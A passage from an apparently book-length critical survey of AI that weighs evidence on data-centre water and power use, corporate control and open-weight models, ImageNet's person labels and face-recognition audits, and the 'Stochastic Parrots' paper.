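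In an email quoted in Sentient's *Everyone's Talking About ChatGPT's Water Use*, Ren calls the bottle figure "time-specific, assumption-based" and says that people should not apply it to today's chatbots. He based it on an energy estimate from EcoLogits, an organisation that tracks the footprint of AI services. EcoLogits now estimates that writing an email with ChatGPT uses about 6 millilitres of water, and Ren attributes the change to better methods and newer data. He still considers the 2024 figure the best estimate possible at the time. Masley argues in *I might have found the specific way* that the figure was 50 to 250 times too high from the start.

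The companies' own numbers vary widely, partly because they measure different things. *Expert Assessment* (2025) compares two of them. Google reports 0.26 millilitres for the median text prompt to its Gemini app, counting only water used at the data centre. The French company Mistral reports 45 millilitres for an answer of 400 tokens (roughly 300 words), and includes water used elsewhere. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that an "average" query uses a fifteenth of a teaspoon, or about 0.3 millilitres, without defining "average" or saying whether the figure includes training.

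All the current estimates suggest that someone who asks a chatbot a few questions a day uses too little water to worry about. These estimates are a poor guide to the industry's total, because people now use AI for much heavier work. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, estimates that the energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. But the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that generating video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer.

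A total can seem large or small depending on the comparison. *How Hungry is AI?* (2025) projects that GPT-4o would evaporate 1.3 to 1.6 billion litres in 2025, and equates this with the annual drinking needs of almost 1.2 million people. Drinking is a tiny part of people's water use. The same amount is a little over a quarter of what homes in Cerrillos used in 2019, or the household water of roughly 25,000 people. The service has hundreds of millions of users.

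### National totals and electricity

American data centres directly consume 17 to 19 billion gallons of water a year, according to the Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026). Their electricity accounted for another 211 billion gallons in 2023. Whether to count this indirect use is disputed. The computing researcher Jonathan Koomey told WIRED that he increasingly thinks it should be left out, because people don't usually count power-station water against other industries.

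On current trends, Han and colleagues expect data centres to withdraw 80 to 150 billion gallons directly in 2030, about 0.6% to 1.1% of what American public water systems withdraw. Data centres' share of the water consumed would be larger, at 4% to 7%, because they evaporate about three-quarters of what they take and other customers about an eighth.

Electricity is the bigger demand. Data centres, including those unrelated to AI, used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, 17% more than the year before, and the IEA expects them to use 950 in 2030. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) puts world consumption in 2025 at 28,600 terawatt-hours, so data centres used about 1.7% of it. Consumption at centres built mainly for AI grew by 50% in 2025. In the United States, data centres used 4.4% of electricity in 2023, and Han and colleagues cite a government-backed projection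 of 6.7% to 12% for 2028.

The IEA's latest annual outlook, from November 2026, warns that data centre construction is pushing power grids towards their limits, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 in *IEA拉响能源“需求警报”* (2026). The agency also expects cooling, largely air conditioning, to account for more than 40% of the growth in the world's energy demand to 2035.

### Newton County

Whether a town can supply a data centre depends on local capacity rather than the national average. The town's waterworks has a limited number of pumps and pipes, which have to meet demand on the hottest day of the year. Many data centres now cool themselves with outside air for most of the year and evaporate water only in hot weather, which reduces their annual water use but not their peak demand. One centre planned in Wisconsin needs about 23,000 gallons on an average day but has asked for 700,000, about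 thirty times as much. The waterworks must be able to supply the full amount, though it will sell very little of it for most of the year.

In 2025 a data centre developer asked for about six million gallons of water a day in Newton County, Georgia. Based on percentages from Han and colleagues, this is about one six-thousandth of the water that American public systems handle daily, but it was more than the county's existing waterworks could provide. "We just don't have the water", a representative of the county's water authority said. Water rates there normally rise by about 2% a year, but they were projected to rise by 33% over two years to pay for upgrades needed for new industrial demand and other growth, unless the county found outside money.

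Masley says he has not found any place in America where a data centre's normal operation has harmed access to water. The Newton County case doesn't contradict him, because the dispute there was about future capacity and who would pay for it, and nobody lost access to water. His favourite comparison, with golf, is also fair within limits. In Maricopa County, Arizona, which includes Phoenix, data centres use 0.12% of the water and golf courses 3.8%. But we can't tell from these annual totals whether a particular waterworks could supply another large customer in August. For Cerrillos, too, I find the daily figure more useful than either side's ratio. At its permitted maximum, the centre would have drawn 14.6 million litres a day, about a tenth of average daily sales across the whole system, which served some 650,000 people. That would have been a serious request in a drought, but far less than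 a thousand towns use.

A data centre refused water for evaporative cooling needs more electricity instead, and needs it on hot afternoons when everyone else's air conditioning is running. Companies report that water cooling cuts a centre's electricity use by 25% to 35%. Some developers contest a refusal. *The Largest Data Center In California Has Been Denied Water For Cooling* (Fadilpasic, 2026) describes one who sued a utility district in the hope of combining the water rights of several plots of farmland.

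The industry could afford the water infrastructure it needs. Han and colleagues value the new water capacity that American data centres need by 2030 at around $10 billion, or $58 billion at most, while the Water Foundation expects technology companies to spend $700 billion on American data centres in 2026 alone. Some companies already pay for waterworks, including one that has pledged up to $400 million for public systems near its new centres in Louisiana. However, construction takes time, and one centre in Indiana will not get its full allocation until 2031. Small utilities also have to bargain with some of the richest companies in the world, often knowing little about what they are being offered.

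### What the companies keep back

That ignorance is partly deliberate. Companies often make local officials sign non-disclosure agreements before they discuss a project. In 2022 a city in Oregon fought the *Oregonian* newspaper for months to withhold figures on Google's water use, arguing that they were a trade secret. Google has since published figures for its individual data centres. Becker (2026) reports in *Data centers are guzzling California’s water. We have no idea how much* that centres in California are spreading into communities short of water, while weak disclosure rules leave the public uninformed.

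Most operators publish only an annual total, often for all their sites together. Han and colleagues compared twelve companies' figures for 2024 and found that water consumption ranged from 0.06 to 1.36 litres per kilowatt-hour of computing, so a county can learn little about a particular applicant from an industry average. Companies rarely reveal peak use and often treat the capacity they have reserved as confidential.

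Electricity figures may improve before water figures do. In March 2026 the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) began three voluntary pilot surveys, asking 196 companies in Texas, Washington state and the Washington, D.C. area to each report on at least one data centre (EIA, 2026). It plans a mandatory national survey afterwards, according to Senator Warren's office (2026). Han and colleagues want companies to report their peak water use as well, which a county like Newton needs to know before it makes any agreement.

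## Open-weight models and the claim that a few companies control AI

Only a few companies build data centres large enough to concern county water authorities, and many critics believe that these companies also control AI. The obvious objection is that anyone can download a powerful open-weight model for free. The maker of such a model publishes its trained weights, so others can run it on their own machines.

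Widder, Whittaker and West answer this objection in *Why ‘open’ AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (*Nature*, 2024). They grant that open models are useful, because outsiders can inspect, reuse and build on them. But publishing a model's weights does not give outsiders the data, labour, software tools and enormous amount of computing needed to make a leading model. They conclude that openness alone does not change the concentration of power in AI, and add that the largest companies use talk of openness to shape policy in their favour. The organisers of the 2018 Montréal workshop had already made a similar point about Google and Facebook.

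### What Meta gave away

Meta's Llama models are the standard example of open-weight models. In July 2024 Meta published Llama 3.1, whose largest version has 405 billion weights. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without telling Meta, train it further on their own data, or switch parts of it off to see what they do. Meta cannot take those copies back, so a Llama user has far more freedom than a ChatGPT customer.

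Meta did not release the training data. It said only that the model was trained on about 15 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) from publicly available sources, so a novelist cannot check whether her book was included. The licence requires any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out to get separate permission, which Meta may refuse. This affects companies that were already very large, such as Google, but not start-ups that grow large later. All users must accept a list of forbidden uses, and in 2025 Meta withheld the Llama 4 licence from companies based in the European Union.

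The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024. As Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) explain, it requires the code, the weights, information about the training data, and permission to use the system for any purpose. Llama does not meet the requirements on data or freedom of use, and few other well-known models would meet the full definition. According to *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), published by Mozilla, which campaigns for open source, none of sixteen notable open releases came with the data recipe that the OSI asks for. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, names EleutherAI's Pythia and the Allen Institute's OLMo as models released with their data and code. He places Nvidia's Nemotron models in between because Nvidia publishes much of their data but not all.

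"Closed" is therefore a fair description of the data. The complaint about licences has weakened since January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use.

The strongest part of the *Nature* argument concerns computing, and it would apply even to a fully open release. Meta reported that training the largest Llama 3.1 took 30.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, one training run would cost about $62 million, so a university could not repeat it even with all of Meta's data and code.

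### Universities and "Big AI"

Whittaker had made the argument about universities three years earlier in *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021), when she was a research professor at New York University who had previously worked at Google. She argues that the celebrated AI advances of the previous decade came mainly from data and computing power held by a few companies, and only secondarily from scientific breakthroughs. In her view, academics who want to study modern AI must therefore rely on those companies for these resources, which gives the companies influence over what the public learns about them. She compares this with the Cold War, when the US military shaped American research and punished some scientists who dissented.

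Biometric Update's *Big Tech control over AI research* lists some of Whittaker's evidence: PhD programmes with company sponsors, company offices on campus, and a partnership in which Amazon and the National Science Foundation funded research on "fairness". Her history begins with AlexNet, the network that transformed image recognition in 2012. Three people at the University of Toronto trained it on two graphics cards made for video games, which fits poorly with an account of corporate resources but shows how much has changed since. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts spending on computing and infrastructure by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which researchers set up in 2021 to work independently of the industry, started with $3.7 million from foundations, less than Anthropic spent in an average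 hour of that quarter.

Her claim about the source of progress looks weaker. In December 2024 DeepSeek reported training its V3 model with 2.8 million chip-hours, about an eleventh of what Meta used for the largest Llama 3.1 model, and V3 did as well on most tests. DeepSeek's figure leaves out earlier experiments, and the company had its own large stock of chips. Even so, a difference that large has to come mostly from technique. It is much harder to establish whether dependence silences academics, because nobody can count the studies that researchers decided not to attempt. Open weights reduce that dependence somewhat, since scholars can now examine strong models without a company's permission, but they still need a company to make the models.

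Media scholars have since named this arrangement "Big AI". In *Big AI*, van der Vlist, Helmond and Ferrari (2024) use the term for the way AI has come to depend on the infrastructure, resources and investments of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. These companies run cloud businesses, which rent out computing power over the internet. In 2023 Amazon had about 32% of the cloud market, Microsoft 22% and Google 11%. Luitse (2024), in *Platform power in AI*, also traces the three companies' power to their cloud infrastructure. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, apply the term to the AI industry and examine how the industry interferes with regulation.

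Van der Vlist and colleagues counted how many of 852 cloud products mentioned AI or machine learning in their documentation. The share was 49% at Google, 37% at Microsoft and 9% at Amazon. This is weak evidence of dependence, since it mostly reflects how each company describes its products. Their account of how customers get locked in is better evidence. A cloud company gives a start-up free credits, the start-up builds its product with that company's tools, and when the credits run out, moving elsewhere would mean rebuilding much of the product. The cloud company also runs the online marketplace where the start-up sells to other customers.

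### Three months behind

If the big companies also controlled what AI can do, nobody else could offer a model nearly as good as theirs. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones, using an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. An open-weight model's lag is how many days its weights came out after the first closed model with the same score or better went on public sale.

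The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337. Moonshot released its weights on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag therefore depends partly on how recently someone released a better open model. At release it was 71 days for Llama 3.1, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3, so open models have stayed a few months behind for over two years without clearly catching up. Epoch AI, using a different index, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026.

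Both figures compare open models with those that companies sell, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. An overall score also hides weaknesses on particular tasks. Mozilla cites an expert-graded test of professional work on which Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 63% of direct comparisons. On another test, which required finding several facts in a text of a million tokens, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 41%.

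The lag also doesn't reflect the hardware needed to run the model. Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich großer KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (>150B)* lists Kimi K3.1 Pro at 2.8 trillion weights. Only 104 billion are active at a time, but the machine has to hold all of the weights in memory. At one byte per weight they fill 2,800 gigabytes, and an H100 holds 80, so the weights alone require 35 chips. At tens of thousands of dollars each, the chips cost roughly a million dollars. (Storing each weight in half a byte would halve the cost.) Mozilla found that the best open model in September trailed the closed leader by three points on another Artificial Analysis index, while the best one that fits on a single server trailed by ten and the best for a single chip by twenty-three. Most people would therefore have to rent computers to use the best open model.

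Customers can still choose which company runs an open-weight model for them. Artificial Analysis lists 22 companies that offer Kimi K3.1 Pro. If one raises its price, a customer can switch to another and keep using the same model, which is impossible when only the model's maker sells it. This loosens the lock-in that van der Vlist and colleagues describe, though a customer who has also built on one cloud's databases and security tools may still find it expensive to leave.

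### Thirteen times cheaper each year

Falling prices are the other evidence against a monopoly over capability. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026), from Epoch AI, tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on each of five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The price of a fixed score fell by about 47% a quarter, which makes it roughly thirteen times cheaper each year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could answer 75% of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly for about $0.30 a question. Less than eighteen months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question.

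How fast prices fall depends on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) collects earlier estimates that range from about threefold a year on one set of competition mathematics problems to a thousandfold a year at some levels of performance. All of them show prices falling. The fall is about six times as fast as the fall in the price of computing, so cheaper chips alone cannot explain it. This is further evidence against Whittaker's view that technique matters little.

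Prices also fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at 66% a quarter, slowing to 32% two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies briefly charge a premium for a new ability until competitors and better technology bring the price down. If so, a company profits from being first only for a short time, and Raschka's three-month figure gives a rough idea of when an open competitor arrives.

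Both models in the example belong to OpenAI, however, and a company can keep its customers while its prices collapse. The economist Tabarrok (2026) concludes in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models threaten the leading companies less than people think, because the leaders' own models keep getting cheaper too. In a reader comment on the Epoch article, Nils Lehr argued that AI companies lose money with their investors' consent, so part of the fall may be a subsidy, and prices could rise once the investors want profits. Mozilla records that DeepSeek already raised its price for generated text by between 2.3 and 4.6 times in August 2026. Open weights limit such increases because other hosts can offer the same model for less.

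Roodman and Bye acknowledge that a benchmark score is not finished work either. A law firm that uses a model to draft contracts also pays for failed attempts and for a lawyer to check the result, and those costs are unlikely to fall thirteenfold a year.

### Who owns the machines

Market data on infrastructure support the critics' claim much better. *'The Gang's All Here' in AI. Amazon, SpaceXSI & Nvidia. ARD #196* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google were still the three largest cloud providers in October 2026, and that Amazon's cloud revenue had grown 39% in a year to $46 billion a quarter. *Hyperscalers commit nearly $2 trillion to secure AI hardware and memory* (Shilov, 2026) attributes $811 billion of that total to Google alone. *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) reports that the big technology companies expected to add $745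 billion in 2026, an amount very few other organisations could spend.

The cloud companies also own parts of the best-known AI developers. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI restructured in October 2025. By then Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic, and Google owned about 14% of the company. When van der Vlist and colleagues wrote, Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. That arrangement ended in January 2025, which gave OpenAI some bargaining power, but the $38 billion contract it signed that November was with Amazon, another of the same three companies.

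The group's membership is changing, though. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, finds that AI developers are becoming owners of giant data centres themselves. Elon Musk's SpaceX owns the largest AI data centre in the world, and Parekh reports that Musk's biggest customer is Anthropic, a competitor. Nvidia had over 80% of the market for graphics processors in 2023, but Epoch AI estimates that shipments of Google's own chips doubled in one quarter of 2026, to the equivalent of two million H100s. China has its own companies, so far on a smaller scale. According to Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, three of the world's sixty or so largest AI data centres are in China, and Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's.

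Customers are harder to count. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to whichever model they choose, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 had open weights, and Mozilla notes that seven of the eight were Chinese. But people use OpenRouter because they want to switch between models, so its rankings are weak evidence about the far larger number of people who use ChatGPT or an assistant built into their office software.

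The critics' claim therefore holds in a narrower form. No company has a monopoly on what models can do, at least among the models on sale, and a buyer who can wait a few months has many suppliers. But a small and slightly shifting group of companies controls the computers that AI runs on. Open weights threaten that group less than they threaten companies that depend on selling access to models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, comes from the largest cloud provider, which earns money whenever somebody rents its computers to run it. Rules for AI developers, such as the recent American state laws, do not change this arrangement. Van der Vlist and colleagues point instead to competition law, particularly the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which can restrict companies that run both a cloud and the marketplace on top of it.

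## ImageNet, face recognition and the politics of labels

Anyone could browse ImageNet, the collection of photographs behind the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition, and read its labels for people, whereas outsiders cannot search the text that Meta used to train Llama. When critics published their findings about ImageNet in September 2019, the researchers who ran it were already finishing their own audit. They eventually deleted 94% of the labels for people.

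### How people got their labels

The ImageNet team set out in 2009 to illustrate English nouns, and ended up with about 14 million photographs in 21,841 categories. Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), a group that includes two of ImageNet's creators, describe the procedure in *Towards Fairer Datasets*. The categories came from WordNet, a kind of dictionary that psychologists and linguists at Princeton began in 1985. The team typed each noun into several search engines and downloaded the results, only about a tenth of which matched the noun. Workers on Mechanical Turk then saw one noun at a time, with its definition and a batch of pictures, and clicked on the pictures that matched. The team included a picture if enough workers agreed on it.

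This works for "Burmese cat", but it went wrong at every step for categories of people. A dictionary should include insults because people use them, but a collection of photographs doesn't need to illustrate them. The team removed the words that WordNet's definitions marked as offensive, but WordNet had not marked every offensive word. Search engines returned the most distinctive pictures, so the images for "Bahamian" mostly showed people in traditional costume. The workers also tended to answer yes when they were unsure, which let in pictures for labels like "philanthropist" that a photograph can't confirm. ImageNet ended up with 1.18 million pictures in 2,832 categories of people.

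### *Excavating AI* and ImageNet Roulette

Kate Crawford, who later wrote *Atlas of AI*, and the artist Trevor Paglen spent two years studying collections of this kind. Their *Excavating AI* (2019) describes a child in sunglasses who was labelled "failure, loser, non-starter, unsuccessful person", and a pregnant woman asleep on a plane who was labelled "snob". Assistant professors and associate professors had separate categories, though a face does not show academic rank.

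Crawford and Paglen argue that deleting the insulting labels from ImageNet would not solve the problem. Anyone who labels a photograph "debtor" assumes that debtors have something visible in common. The two compare this assumption to physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from faces. Whoever draws up the list of labels also decides what kinds of people there are. Crawford and Paglen go too far when they treat "corn" and "losers" as the same sort of problem, because ears of corn do look alike. But their argument is convincing for anything a camera cannot record, such as debt.

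To demonstrate the labels, Paglen's studio trained a model on only the person categories and put it online as ImageNet Roulette. When a visitor uploaded a photograph, a program found the face and the model returned a category. Ruiz (2019), in *Leading online database to remove 600,000 images*, reports that an editor at the Verge was labelled a "pipe smoker" and a "flight attendant", while a Black user got only racial terms, some of them offensive, for every picture he tried. Paglen, in *ImageNet Roulette*, calls the project a provocation.

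ImageNet Roulette was good evidence about ImageNet's labels but weak evidence about products in use. Its model had to choose from a list full of insults, so it was bound to return some. Most researchers used only the 1,000 categories of ImageNet's annual contest, three of which describe people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player).

### The audit

The dates don't support Ruiz's headline, which suggested that the art project had made ImageNet remove 600,000 pictures. The announcement came five days after Crawford and Paglen opened an exhibition of training images in Milan, but Yang and colleagues write that they started the work on their own in September 2018. They disabled most downloads in January 2019 and submitted their paper that August. Critics' earlier research probably did influence the audit, since the announcement cites Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression* and *Gender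 Shades*, a 2018 study of commercial face software.

Twelve graduate students reviewed all 2,832 of ImageNet's person categories and flagged 1,593 of them (56%) as potentially unsafe. Of these, 438 were offensive in any context, such as slurs, and 1,155 were sensitive, such as "orphan" or "Zen Buddhist", which are harmless until applied to a stranger's photograph. Mechanical Turk workers then rated, from 1 to 5, how easily each of the other 1,239 words brought a picture to mind. "Hobbyist" scored 1.20 and "rock star" 4.86. The team judged words scoring below 4 unsuitable for training, which removed 1,081 categories and left 158, with 133,697 pictures.

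Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the rating sometimes measured the wrong thing. "Daughter" got a perfect 5.0 because people with daughters find the word easy to picture, although a photograph cannot show whether a woman is a daughter.

In March 2021 the team removed the rejected categories from the official download (ImageNet, 2021), but few people switched to the new version. In *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, Luccioni and Crawford (2024) checked 65 image models in a popular public library. Only one of the 20 that dated from after the clean-up had used the cleaned data, and 32 of the 65 had used Google's own copy of the old version. Researchers probably keep the old data partly so that they can compare new models with earlier ones. Luccioni and Crawford also found 25,593 pictures from deleted categories still in the dataset under other labels, including some that had been labelled "lover"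 and were now labelled "bosom".

### Faces on the gallery wall

The Milan exhibition displayed 17 training sets, according to Apollo's *Trevor Paglen trains his sights on the rise of machine vision*. One was JAFFE, a set of 213 photographs of ten Japanese women posing expressions such as happiness and fear. Michael Lyons, who created JAFFE with two colleagues in 1996, had not given permission for its display. The women had agreed to the use of their photographs only in non-commercial scientific research. *Excavating "Excavating AI"* (Lyons, 2020) recounts how visitors and press photographers spread the pictures online, until Getty Images was selling one in which a woman was recognisable.

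Crawford said in an interview that people who saw a face they knew could ask for its removal. Lyons answers that consent has to come first. He also reports that the Prada foundation, which hosted the show, defended it as non-commercial scientific research. In *Indiscretions of a Contemporary Artist*, Lyons (2021) adds that Paglen replied vaguely to his first complaint and later accused him on Twitter of harassment and of trying to shut down criticism of training data. Critics do need to show what a dataset contains, but JAFFE involved only ten women, and Lyons's team could have helped to ask them for consent.

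Lyons also complained that Crawford and Paglen described JAFFE inaccurately. They used it as an example of a training set and wrote that its purpose was to help machines recognise emotions. Lyons (2021) explains in *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated* that his team made it to test a mathematical model of cells in the brain's visual cortex. Sixty women rated how strongly each face showed each of six expressions, and the team checked whether faces with similar ratings were also similar in the model. Machine learning researchers later adopted the pictures.

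Lyons was right about this. The journal *AI & Society*, which had republished the essay, removed the sentence about JAFFE's purpose and a figure that raised "copyright and consent concerns", according to Crawford and Paglen's *Correction* (2021). But Lyons's data support the critics' broader argument that expressions don't come with fixed labels. Observers rated fear highest in only 25% of the fear poses. In a later study, 82% of Japanese participants saw anger in one of the angry poses, but only 34% of Americans did.

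### Gender Shades

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru instead measured how often, and for whom, commercial programs were wrong when they labeled a photographed face "male" or "female". Existing test collections consisted mostly of lighter-skinned faces, so they gathered portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and sorted them by skin type with a dermatologist's help. *Gender Shades* (2018) reported that products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese service Face++ were right 88% to 94% of the time overall. For darker-skinned women, two of the three were wrong more than a third of the time, compared with half the time for random guessing.

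Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies. They published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

| Company | Errors on lighter men, first audit | Errors on darker women, first audit | Errors on darker women, re-audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | not tested | 31.4% |
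| Kairos | not tested | not tested | 22.5% |

The companies in the first audit had improved a great deal by the re-audit, while the two added to it, including Amazon, did about as badly as the others had at first. This suggests that the publicity made a difference, since general progress would have helped Amazon too. The improvement may be smaller on other pictures, because the re-audit used the same portraits and the companies had time to prepare. Amazon correctly objected that classifying a face by gender is a different task from identifying a person, so *Gender Shades* does not measure how often police software picks the wrong person.

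### How accurate face recognition is now

Face recognition compares a face with stored photographs and reports those whose similarity scores are above a threshold. It can miss the right person or match the wrong one. In 2018 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that the best program missed the right person in 0.2% of searches through 26.6 million photographs, down from 4% in 2014. The leading programs have improved since. In 2019 NIST tested 189 programs for differences between demographic groups. Many were 10 to 100 times more likely to match the wrong person when the faces were African or East Asian than when they were Eastern European, but some of the most accurate had hardly any gap.

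Some face recognition systems that police use still have a racial gap in false matches. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the program police used to search their national database, and the results were published in December 2025. At a low threshold, which finds more suspects but also flags more innocent people, the program returned a false match in 0.04% of searches for white people who were not in the database, compared with 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people.

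London's Metropolitan Police use a different program on live cameras. They reported that it scanned over three million faces in the year to September 2025, with 962 arrests and ten false alerts. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black, a worrying proportion but a very small number. With about one false alert per 300,000 faces, the complaint about errors is much weaker here. The complaint about surveillance still applies, because police could also use a network of cameras that recognises people reliably to track their movements. The police scanned more than 3,000 faces for each arrest, and people can reasonably disagree about whether the arrests justify that much scanning.

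Reducing errors can also create new problems. After *Gender Shades*, IBM tried to make its data more balanced by collecting photos of almost a million faces from the photo-sharing site Flickr, without asking the people pictured. Crawford and Paglen argue that such "diversity" mainly makes surveillance more efficient.

### Labels that are doubtful even when they are right

In *Gender Shades*, an "error" was a classification that differed from the researchers' own label, which they chose from two options using a politician's name, title and appearance. Luccioni and Crawford think that nobody should assign an identity from a picture. They point out that a woman holding a child may not be a mother. Microsoft partly accepted this view in June 2022, when it announced that it would retire the features of its face software that guessed gender, age and emotional state. Since February 2025 the European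 Union has banned most emotion recognition at work and in schools, as well as systems that infer traits such as race or sexual orientation from people's faces.

Audits like *Gender Shades*, however, depend on labelling people from pictures, because they have to sort faces by gender and skin type to find gaps in accuracy. Yang and colleagues also needed such labels, and had workers record the apparent gender, skin colour and age of people in 13,900 ImageNet pictures. They decided not to publish the labels for individual pictures, and planned a tool that would rebalance a category without revealing them. Luccioni and Crawford prefer collections like Casual Conversations, in which paid volunteers state their own age and gender, though this solves the problem only for new data.

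Newer image models learn from captions instead of a fixed list of labels, but someone still has to choose the labels when using them to classify images. In 2021, OpenAI's researchers tested CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet, on photos of faces. The labels they gave it included some for criminals and animals, and it put 35% of the children aged three to nine under one of those. When they added the label "child", the share fell to 4%.

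### What researchers value and what they leave out

Abeba Birhane, Pratyusha Kalluri and colleagues (2022) studied the priorities of the whole field in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*. They took 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, published in 2008–09 and 2018–19, and marked, sentence by sentence, the qualities that authors used to justify or praise their work. They identified 59 values, and performance, generalisation, efficiency and novelty were among the most common. Only 15% of the papers connected the work to a societal need, and 1% discussed possible harms. The share of papers with an author from a big technology company rose from 13% to 47% between the two periods.

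A paper about a faster training method may have no specific harm to discuss, and NeurIPS, one of the conferences, began requiring statements on broader impact in 2020, after the last paper in the sample. But the counts help explain why ImageNet's person labels stayed online for a decade. The contest left nearly all of them out, so they had little effect on the scores that researchers cared about.

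Kalluri and colleagues later traced computer-vision papers to the patents that cited them, and found that the number of papers cited by surveillance patents had grown more than fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s. In *Abstracted Away*, Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa (2026) recall that this study disturbed them in their first month as graduate students. Older colleagues advised them to build "ethical" versions of the technology and warned them against becoming merely the "ethics person" in their area. Like Philip Agre, they write about their field from the inside. Over six months, they recorded 16 hours of conversation about their experiences and looked for patterns.

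Raman and colleagues mainly argue that researchers apply abstraction to people as well as to code, leaving out some details and stressing others. They accept that programmers have to do this, but they object when researchers drop details that matter for the purpose at hand. They distinguish four ways this happens. A field can discount what some people know, lose sight of why it started a project, treat everyone a system affects as interchangeable, or teach researchers to keep an emotional distance from harm.

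Three people who already agreed with one another cannot show how common any of this is, but one of their examples is convincing without the framework. In an introductory course, they had to predict insurance risk from medical records after first deleting the patients whose data looked abnormal. A discussion question asked who those patients might be, but the exercise then continued unchanged. Some abnormal records are typing errors and should be deleted. Others belong to people with rare or severe illnesses, whose costs an insurer most needs to predict, and a model trained without these patients will predict their costs worst.

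## The "Stochastic Parrots" paper and the dispute over what language models can do

Two years after *Gender Shades*, Timnit Gebru was co-leading Google's ethical AI team and writing a paper on large language models, which Google had begun to use in its search engine. The other lead author was Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington who works on language technology. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) asked whether such models could be too big. Before the paper appeared, a dispute over it ended Gebru's career at Google. "Stochastic" means involving chance. Both critics and enthusiasts now use "stochastic parrot" as shorthand for the view that language models produce text without understanding it.

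### Four arguments against bigger models

Bender and colleagues began with the environmental effects of large language models. One figure they cited, an estimate of carbon emissions that Crawford also used, turned out to be far too high. They added that the people harmed by these effects seldom benefit from the models. Their example was the Maldives, which may be under water by 2100, though nobody was building a large model for Dhivehi, the language spoken there.

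"Stochastic Parrots" says that training BERT, the model in Google's search engine, took about as much energy as a flight across America. *Generative Theories, Pretrained Responses* (2024), an essay in the literature journal *PMLA*, replies that tens of thousands of flights cross the continent every day. The estimate was also for one passenger's share of a flight, not the whole plane's. The comparison was therefore a weak argument about the models of the time, though the growth of data centres has since strengthened it.

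Bender and colleagues also argued that a huge collection of training text can still be narrow. GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. In 2016, 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. OpenAI filtered the text for GPT-3 by training a program to pick out pages similar to GPT-2's. Google's engineers cleaned another large collection by discarding every page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words, mostly to do with sex. This removed pornography, but also pages where gay men used words like "twink" about themselves. Bender and colleagues wanted researchers to collect only as much text as they could document.

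The leading companies did the opposite, and outsiders still can't check what most models learned from, so this criticism still applies. Bender and colleagues also worried that even large companies could not afford to retrain models often enough to keep up with changing social attitudes, but companies now release new models several times a year.

They also argued that the field was putting its effort in the wrong place. About 26% of the papers they sampled from three leading conferences cited BERT, and much of that work went into beating tests of language understanding, where high scores could mislead. Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao had found in 2019 that BERT did well on a test of reasoning about arguments by reacting to telltale words, and did no better than guessing when they added negated versions of the examples. Bender and colleagues asked whether researchers had learned anything about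 building machines that understand, or had been "led down the garden path".

"Stochastic Parrots" encouraged research on alternatives to ever larger language models. Its argument was reasonable when applied to BERT, but it was wrong about which research would succeed, because larger models and further training produced nearly all the abilities now in dispute. Nobody can know what the same money would have achieved if spent on smaller models and curated data, but the researchers who did work on them have not produced anything comparable.

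The last argument gave the paper its title. Bender and colleagues described a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how such forms usually combine, "without any reference to meaning". People read meaning into the output because they do this with all language. When they read a letter from a stranger, they guess who wrote it, what the writer knows and what the writer wants, and they can't help doing the same with a machine's text.

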